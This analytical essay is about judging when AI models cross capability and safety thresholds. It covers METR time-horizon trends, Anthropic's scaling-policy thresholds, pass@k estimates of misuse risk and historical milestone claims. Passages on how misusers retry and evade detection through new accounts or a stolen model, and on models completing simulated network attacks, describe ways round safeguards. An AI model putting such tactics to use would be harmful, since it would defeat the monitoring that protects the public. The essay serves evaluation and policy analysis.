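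The limitations note's defense of the method is that the most important result was the rate of growth, originally one doubling every six or seven months, and that the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less. If every task were twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same.

Even an error that affects only the latest model has a limited effect on a doubling time measured over a long period. On the January suite, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. An error of a factor of two in the Opus 4.6 horizon would change that by only about 15%. The doubling time would be 5.2 months if the true horizon were 6 hours, and 4.0 months if it were 24 hours.

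The published reanalyses support this. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, including those that changed the horizons greatly. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. In a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee responded to the suggestion that the logistic curve itself creates the exponential trend. The employee fitted a cruder curve and still found an exponential trend.

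The defence is weaker for recent growth. A change of suite was enough to alter the doubling time for models released since 2023:

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Errors that grow with task length are the most serious, because newer models succeed at longer tasks. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a year contains 3.3 doublings. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were double the true values and those for shorter tasks were accurate, about one of those doublings would come from the error, and the real doubling time would be about 5.1 months. According to the limitations note, such an error could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler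 could not rule out an error in the other direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, their times would make those tasks look too short, and real growth would be faster than reported.

People also disagree about what is growing exponentially. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* notes that o3 solved 66% of the tasks, GPT-5 70% and Opus 4.5 75%, yet Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's time horizon and three times o3's. The METR employee agrees that raw scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, and that the trend looks exponential because task lengths in the suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The trend is not artificial, since longer tasks are harder for the models, but a gain of five percentage points, which could come from about eight tasks in a suite of 170, is enough to double the horizon.

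METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which could suggest that the result does not depend on its particular tasks. A critic writing in Transformer, an AI publication, objects that these comparisons share many of the same weaknesses: the estimates of how long humans take are often guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If so, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparisons, like the five past warming levels, are not independent.

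The trend is also a less reliable guide to future horizons than to past ones. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth models to the January data and found that they matched it about equally well. The four models gave similar values for the horizons METR had already measured, but very different forecasts.

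## How AI developers decide that a safety threshold has been reached

A *safety threshold* is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. By contrast, nothing happens automatically when METR reports that a model's time horizon has passed two hours or forty. A developer can misjudge whether a model has reached a safety threshold in two ways, and the mistakes aren't equally serious. If it misses a real crossing, it may release a model that helps someone make a weapon. Reporting a crossing that hasn't happened means paying for unnecessary safeguards or delaying a useful product.

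Suppose a missed crossing costs M times as much as a false alarm, and that the safeguards would prevent the harm. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of 1 − p. Acting is cheaper whenever:

p > 1 / (1 + M)

If missing a real crossing would do as much harm as acting on a false one, the developer should act once a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss would do 20 times as much harm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches about 5%.

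A developer that adds safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a crossing is applying a rule of this kind, usually without the numbers. The phrase doesn't imply that anyone has seen the model do the dangerous thing, let alone do it reliably. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and so did much of the analysis that a crossing would have required.

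False alarms can also do harm beyond lost sales. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. This is a reason to use a smaller M, but the company choosing M bears most of the harm from a false alarm and only a small part of the harm from a missed crossing.

### Two thresholds in Anthropic's policy

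Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July in version 3.4, lists four thresholds. These two show how differently a developer can define a crossing:

| | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as crossing | A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to guide such a project | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation |
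| Number of attempts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Required success rate | Not specified | Not specified |
| Numerical cut-off | None | Twice the earlier rate of progress, for the second route only |
| Early warning | No stated margin | Expected progress counts as well as observed progress |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive each risk report. They must approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. External reviewers can publish criticism but don't make the decision.

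Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy therefore has no rule on whether one success among several attempts counts as a crossing. In practice, Anthropic does pay attention to best results. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it listed as a shortcoming that some evaluations had lacked "best-of-N" (making several attempts and keeping the best).

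*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 for the weapons threshold, taken from the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. People used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This maximum is the right statistic if one workable plan is enough to cause harm.

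Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below the threshold but asks what score would have put it above. Without an answer, each new model can score a little higher than the last without any model being judged to have crossed the threshold. Setting a cut-off in advance would help, although a score of 6 out of 10 from a small panel of graders would still be hard to interpret.

An older version of Anthropic's policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", so that tests would give warning while reaching the dangerous level would still take a sixfold increase in effective training compute. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques and had relied on rough predictions instead. In the current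 policy, Anthropic gives no such number but suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for automated research.

### The argument from retries and scale

Someone who wants to misuse a model can retry after a failure, so if they can recognise a working answer, the relevant statistic is pass@k. Rare behaviour can also appear without anyone trying to produce it. A model that does something harmful in one conversation in a million will do it about a thousand times in a billion conversations, but a tester who samples 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

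A run of failures is therefore weak reassurance. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 3%. At a 3% success rate, someone else making 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. However many attempts a tester makes, if they all fail, the tester still cannot rule out at that confidence level that the model would probably succeed at least once in the same number of new attempts.

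Testers can get further by predicting pass@k for more attempts than they can afford to make. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, used between 1 and 100 attempts per problem to predict results for up to 10,000. The average success rate is again not enough. In this invented example, it is 1% in every row:

| Success rates on individual prompts | 1 attempt per prompt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
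|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| Mostly near zero, with a few much higher | 1% | 22% | 50% |
| 100% on one prompt in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The middle row is based on the assumption that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 (here with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). Kazdan and colleagues fit such a curve to the number of successes and attempts on every prompt, then use it to calculate the expected pass@k.

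They also send each new attempt to the prompt with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the prompt with the fewest attempts. Pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest prompts, so it helps little to learn whether a prompt succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. According to their formula for the best allocation, the prompts most worth sampling when k is 1,000 succeed about once in 2,000 attempts.

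For each of three sets of problems (harmful requests, mathematics and programming contests), a new method used 10,000 attempts in total to predict the results of 10,000 attempts at every problem. Its predictions were much closer to the actual results than those of earlier methods. One common method fits a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales, which gives wrong predictions if the trend over a small number of attempts doesn't hold over a large number.

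The method still depends on the beta curve having the right shape near zero, where the tester has seen few or no successes. It also requires marking thousands of outcomes as success or failure. A tester can do that when the model either answers or refuses a harmful request, but not when experts must read and grade each weapons plan.

### When retries don't help

Failed attempts can attract attention. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the developer notices and permanently blocks the user with probability d. The chance that the user succeeds before being blocked is:

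p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

A user whose attempts each have a 1% chance of success will eventually succeed if they keep trying and are never detected. If the developer catches 1% of failed attempts and bans the user when it does, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 50%. If it catches 10%, the chance falls to about 9%. A user who can keep opening new accounts can continue after a ban. Someone who has stolen the model can retry without being monitored, which is one reason Anthropic's policy covers model theft as well as misuse of its products.

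Retries can also be expensive or impossible. In a project with ten steps, each with a 50% success rate, someone who can check every step and try it up to four times has a 52% chance of finishing, compared with 0.1% for someone who gets one attempt at each step. Software is often like the first case. A physical experiment that uses up scarce material is closer to the second, and the person may not find out which step failed.

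The argument is therefore strongest for harms that someone can attempt cheaply and privately, with a quick way to tell whether an attempt worked. It applies less well to Anthropic's first route to the automated research threshold, which requires reliable performance, because a model that completes a research project once in ten attempts cannot replace the whole research staff.

### METR's assessments of Claude Mythos

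METR has assessed several versions of Mythos for their ability to automate AI research, which is the subject of this threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which metrics and information to focus on.

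METR could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's ability without more and harder tasks. A test can rule out an ability only if the model clearly fails at tasks no harder than that ability requires. Success on the hardest available tasks shows only that the model's ability is at least that high. METR relied partly on the recent trend and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement is consistent with Mythos 5 occasionally finishing such a project.

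For the next version, METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It added only a few tests of its own. METR had far more data than 38 tasks would provide, but it depended on the company it was assessing.

In November, METR (2026) published the view of Mythos 5.2 it had formed by 23 September. It rated the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of information from Anthropic and a strong result on a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

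These summaries don't establish whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold. A model that can't fully automate research could also still cross the threshold by the second route, because AI can speed up research long before it can replace every researcher. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for missing that possibility and for relying on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

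### A threshold on the pace of progress

The second route requires measuring the whole company's progress. Anthropic defines doubling as achieving in one year what would have taken two at the earlier rate. If effective compute used to grow ninefold in a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because progress also depends on computing power. The earlier rate has to be based on at least three generations of models, but the policy sets no minimum period for measuring the new rate.

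METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress had sped up this much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. The main public measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

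Since October 2025, this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This lower ratio could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

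METR judged the overall figure to be "around twice", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) opens with the broader claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly, and mentions the limit only later.

An estimate of 1.9 is just below the cut-off of 2. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Whether that counts as a crossing depends on the decision rule. A developer that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would wait, but one that treats a missed crossing as 20 times as bad as a false alarm would have acted long before.

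Readers outside Anthropic cannot check most of the case. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Models come out only a few times a year, so the growth rate since October 2025 rests on few points. One unusually good model can make a line through them steeper even if progress afterwards continues at the old rate. In this invented example, the index used to rise by 15 points a year:

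| Months after the change | Growth doubles to 30 points a year | One jump of 7.5 points, then 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +10 | +12.5 |
| 8 | +20 | +17.5 |
| 12 | +30 | +22.5 |
| 24 | +60 | +37.5 |

If scores vary by two or three points for other reasons, the first two models aren't enough to tell which column is right. The difference becomes clear only with later models. Someone who looked only at the first model after the jump would calculate a rate of 37.5 points a year, 2.5 times the true rate.

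The distinction matters for the policy because a single jump worth a year's progress would give two years of progress in one, even with no lasting change in speed. Anthropic's definition partly guards against this by also requiring that the doubling plausibly owes a lot to automation, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The suspected jump came with Mythos, a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier Opus line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR was also confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

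*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos combined with a smaller change of slope also fits well. In that fit, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier slope, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks after the first Mythos model. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which suggests to dprkay that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, they add less evidence than two separate generations would.

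dprkay agrees that progress has sped up, and thinks METR is probably right that the current rate is about twice the old one, but that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The unreleased models seem to rule out a jump with no change in slope. The public data can't show whether the new slope is 1.6 or 2 times the old one, and the threshold is at the top of that range.

Another objection concerns the cause. In a comment on METR's study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the forum user nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration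 on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

If that were the whole explanation, the doubling would be real but would not meet Anthropic's definition, because a better training method would have caused it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for that conclusion, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the rival explanation.

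### How Anthropic reached its decision

Anthropic's statements changed over about three months. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private report.

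In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By then Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and had not seen the redacted evidence, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

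The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in a filing for its share sale that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based the conclusion in the filing on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

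Mowshowitz objects to the system card's answer, which came days after METR's estimate. The objection has some force, because the second route to the threshold depends on the speed of progress, not on any one model having a particular ability. The filing is closer to the policy's criterion, which is whether Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. It amounts to a forecast that progress will be fast enough, so it doesn't confirm when progress doubled.

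Under Anthropic's policy, the crossing brings a requirement for outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out important information, along with plans for stronger security and closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. It does not require Anthropic to pause, which is a separate decision. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

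## Chess, the Turing test, the mathematics olympiad and a cyberattack test

Only later models will show whether Anthropic announced its crossing too early or too late. Some older claims that AI had crossed a threshold can already be checked against later evidence.

### Chess

In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet two AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the deciding match against the program Chess 4.7 in 1978 by 4.5 points to 1.5, with a draw counting as half a point. But the program won one game, the first that a computer had won against a master, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a timeline by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. The headline "Computer beats chess master" would have been accurate, even though Levy won the match. In 1989, he lost a match 4–0 to Deep Thought, a machine developed by students at Carnegie Mellon University.

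The Fredkin Prize for computer chess, also based at Carnegie Mellon, had three stages: $5,000 for the first machine of master strength, $10,000 for an intermediate level and $100,000 for the first machine to beat a world champion. To win the intermediate prize, a computer needed a performance rating of 2500 over 25 consecutive games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A performance rating is the rating that best fits a player's results against those opponents, and 2500 is roughly grandmaster level.

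Deep Thought qualified for the Fredkin Intermediate Prize in 1988 after uneven results. In August it tied for eighteenth place at the US Open, where bugs hurt its play, according to Berliner's *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (1989). In November it beat Bent Larsen, then 96th in the world, which The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) describes as the first computer win over a grandmaster in tournament play. It also shared first place at a tournament in Los Angeles with a performance rating of 2745, but its overall rating afterwards was 2551. Judging it by that tournament alone would have overrated it by almost 200 points. The 25-game rule limited this kind of error because the bad games in between also counted.

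Even over 25 games, chance typically moves a performance rating by about 60 points, so a machine with a true strength of 2440 would reach 2500 in roughly one series out of six.

Reports described the prize rules inconsistently. Time described the intermediate prize as an award for the first computer with a grandmaster rating, while another page of the Chessprogramming wiki gives the level as international master, a lower title. When IBM's Deep Blue team collected the $100,000 in 1997, GameSpot's *Deep Blue Team Wins, Again* said the prize was for the first computer to beat a grandmaster, although Deep Thought had done that nine years earlier.

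Deep Blue won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, but lost the six-game match 4–2. An upgraded version won the six-game rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. Six games are too few to show which player is stronger. A machine with only a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least one game in 47% of six-game matches. If half of the games are drawn, two equal players each have a 39% chance of winning the match, and a player rated 100 points below the opponent has about a 10% chance.

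IBM then retired Deep Blue, so nobody could settle the question with more games. Kasparov and the next champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew matches against other programs in 2002 and 2003. In 2005, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's leading players, 5.5–0.5, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2. Machines therefore became clearly superior to the best human players about nine years after their first win against a champion.

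### The Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether people could tell them from humans in a text conversation. He set no pass mark but predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

The University of Reading used this prediction as the pass mark for a competition in June 2014. A program would pass if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time. Five programs each faced 30 judges, and ten judges (33%) mistook one of them, Eugene Goostman, for a human. The university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a computer had passed the test "for the very first time", and Computer Weekly's *Turing Test 2014 marks historic milestone in artificial intelligence* (2014) repeated the claim.

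Nine of the 30 judges would have been exactly 30%, so the program passed by the smallest possible margin. A program that fooled judges 25% of the time would fool at least ten out of 30 in about a fifth of such contests. If all five programs had been that good, at least one would have passed about two-thirds of the time.

Critics also objected that the program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped to excuse odd replies, as Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) noted. One of its developers, Vladimir Veselov, had said the character's age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, was among the experts who disputed the claim, according to the college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. The University of Reading later corrected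 its description of the program as a "supercomputer" but kept the claim that it had passed.

Eleven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much larger test, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then chose which was human. Random guessing would pick the AI 50% of the time, but interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. Jones and Bergen had registered their hypotheses in advance. They tested both undergraduates and paid online participants, and each group picked GPT-4.5 clearly more than half the time.

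The researchers chose the models and prompts that did best in an exploratory study of seven models and five prompts. They then ran new games, so any luck in the exploratory study did not inflate the 73%.

GPT-4.5's result depended heavily on its instructions, which told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With a simpler prompt, it won only 36% of its games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% overall. Among the online participants it won 27%, which is not far below the pass mark used in 2014.

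Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if interrogators are not significantly better than chance at spotting it, which is easier with fewer games. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42% of 76 games against online participants. That was not significantly below 50%, but 42% of 300 games would have been. The 73% result avoids this problem because it was significantly above 50% in both groups.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a replication with 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they gave the same persona to GPT-5, which won 89 of 150 games (59%). ELIZA fell to 17%. The result held up with another model and longer conversations, though by a smaller margin. Nobody has shown that it would hold against trained interrogators or over several hours. The new title also replaces "the Turing Test" with "a standard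 three-party Turing test", which is a slightly narrower claim. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems, rather than how intelligent it is.

### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2025, a gold medal required 35 points out of 42. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had scored exactly 35 by solving the first five problems. Of the 630 students, 26 scored higher, according to Scientific American.

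IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, disclosed that Google's system explored several solutions in parallel and that the company had given it hints and a collection of good solutions to other problems. They added in a footnote that the IMO had reviewed the answers but not the system or process that produced them. OpenAI said that its model had worked under the students' time limits without tools or internet access. Neither company said in its announcement how many attempts the submitted proofs had taken.

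The number of runs matters when a score is exactly at the cut-off. A system with a 90% chance of solving each of five of the olympiad's six problems, and no chance of solving the sixth, would solve all five in only 59% of runs.

The mathematician Terence Tao raised this kind of objection at the time. He imagined a team leader who lets six students work together, submits only their best solution to each problem, and silently withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. Tao therefore declined to comment on any self-reported result unless the developer had disclosed its method before the competition.

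Mowshowitz replied in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the objections were valid but mattered mainly for comparing models. He argued that most students would score almost nothing even with nearly all of Tao's changes, and that an AI can also work on many solutions in parallel in real use. This fairly defends the claim that an AI system could produce such proofs, but it doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

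The public could not yet use either system. Publicly available models scored below 40% on the same problems, according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions. The claim that AI had reached gold level was therefore true that summer, even though the models people could use were far below it.

Headlines about the same scores also gave opposite impressions. Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) reported that the companies said their models had "won gold medals", although the models had matched a gold-medal score without being contestants. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* was also accurate, since five students had perfect marks.

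A year later, AI systems did better on a new set of problems. Models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Xiaohongshu said IMO organisers had graded the solutions and allowed no human intervention. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42. The investor Deedy Das informally tested four more models on the problems and reported perfect scores for all of them.

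In a test by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, even a cheap open-weight model scored 30 points, one above that year's gold cut-off (*DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*). Cline had first fixed faults in its scaffold, so the score may reflect the scaffold as much as the model. But so many developers have now succeeded on new problems that a lucky run can no longer explain gold-level scores.

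Harder mathematics took a little longer. In June 2026, the best AI solved six of ten research problems in a test called First Proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that AI still fell short of top mathematicians. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026. By the middle of the year, Claude Fable 5 scored about 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In November, sixteen months after the first gold-level scores, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

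### The cyberattack test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has two simulations of an attack on a computer network. A model completes a simulation only if it carries out the whole attack. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyberattack simulation The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not complete the other simulation, Cooling Tower.

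With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute did not need a more precise figure to conclude that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

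A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The increase from three successes to six could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still have at least three more successes about 13% of the time. But a small improvement could also have caused the increase. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the rate of complete attacks from 30% to 60%.

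Some headlines left out the failures. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* stated in its headline that the model had cleared all of the institute's cyberattack simulations, and TokenFeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* made a broader claim. Both articles gave the success rates in the text. There were only two simulations, the model had failed 11 of its 20 attempts at them, and the institute was already developing harder ones. By contrast, UC Today reported the April result as a full completion "only in a minority of attempts".

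People also disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that much of the disagreement arose because two versions shared the name. The early version was about level with GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave to partner companies in April was much stronger. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses, and estimated that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It found less evidence of a leap in discovering new weaknesses, because companies had also started spending much more on looking for them.

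The benchmarks in that index measure success in different ways. Most count single attempts, but OpenAI counts a simulated network as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and Anthropic's test on financial software allows eight attempts. Mythos Preview's 100% on Anthropic's test therefore doesn't mean it succeeded on every attempt.

By the summer, models were reliable on some cyber tasks but not on complete attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest of the institute's narrower tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. But on a benchmark of end-to-end scenarios from the security company Irregular, it completed 29.2% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5, completed 36.7%.

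### Which claims held up

| Claim | Evidence at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can beat the world chess champion (1996) | One win in six games | A match win in 1997, clear superiority by about 2005 |
| Eugene Goostman passed the Turing test (2014) | 10 of 30 judges | Nothing comparable from that program |
| GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test (2025) | 185 of 254 games | GPT-5 won 89 of 150 longer games |
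| AI reached gold level at the olympiad (2025) | 35 of 42 points, unknown number of attempts | Perfect scores from several developers in 2026 |
| Mythos Preview can complete a simulated attack (2026) | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 for a newer version a month later |

The claims about chess, the olympiad and the cyberattack test were all true when people first made them. Stronger results followed in all three cases, after about nine years in chess and one year in mathematics, but complete cyberattacks were still unreliable when Epoch AI published its review in June. These cases can't show how often early claims come true, because people tend to remember the ones that did.

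Apart from being early, the Goostman claim was weak because its pass mark was so low that a 1960s chatbot could come close to it, and because the test was too small to show that the program had passed even that mark. GPT-4.5, which succeeded later, used a completely different technology. Like Goostman, it relied on a youthful persona, but it had to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

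The most misleading wording left out the success rate, as in "passed every cyberattack test". "Passed the Turing test" misled readers in 2014 because few would have guessed that a program could pass by convincing only a third of the judges. With the olympiad, the greater risk was reading too little into the result. Anyone who concluded from "Human teens beat AI" that gifted students would stay ahead for years would have been wrong by the next olympiad.

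## How long reliable performance takes to follow the first success

To find out how often reliable performance follows a first success, we need a record that includes the cases where it didn't follow. Epoch AI has a record close to this for its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, because it has given the same problems to many models and kept the results. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a correct answer is very unlikely to be a guess.

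### FrontierMath in October 2025

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that the best single run on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers scored 29%. But 165 of the problems (57%) had been solved at least once by some model.

Most of these successes were repeated. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only model that could search the web, which solved 14 problems that no other group did.

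Rerunning GPT-5 brought diminishing returns. It solved 29% of the problems in one run, 39% in at least one of four runs, and 46% in at least one of 32. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it 100 more times on each, and it failed every time. GPT-5 could still have a small chance of solving them. If a problem has ten steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, it needs about 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of solving the problem at least once.

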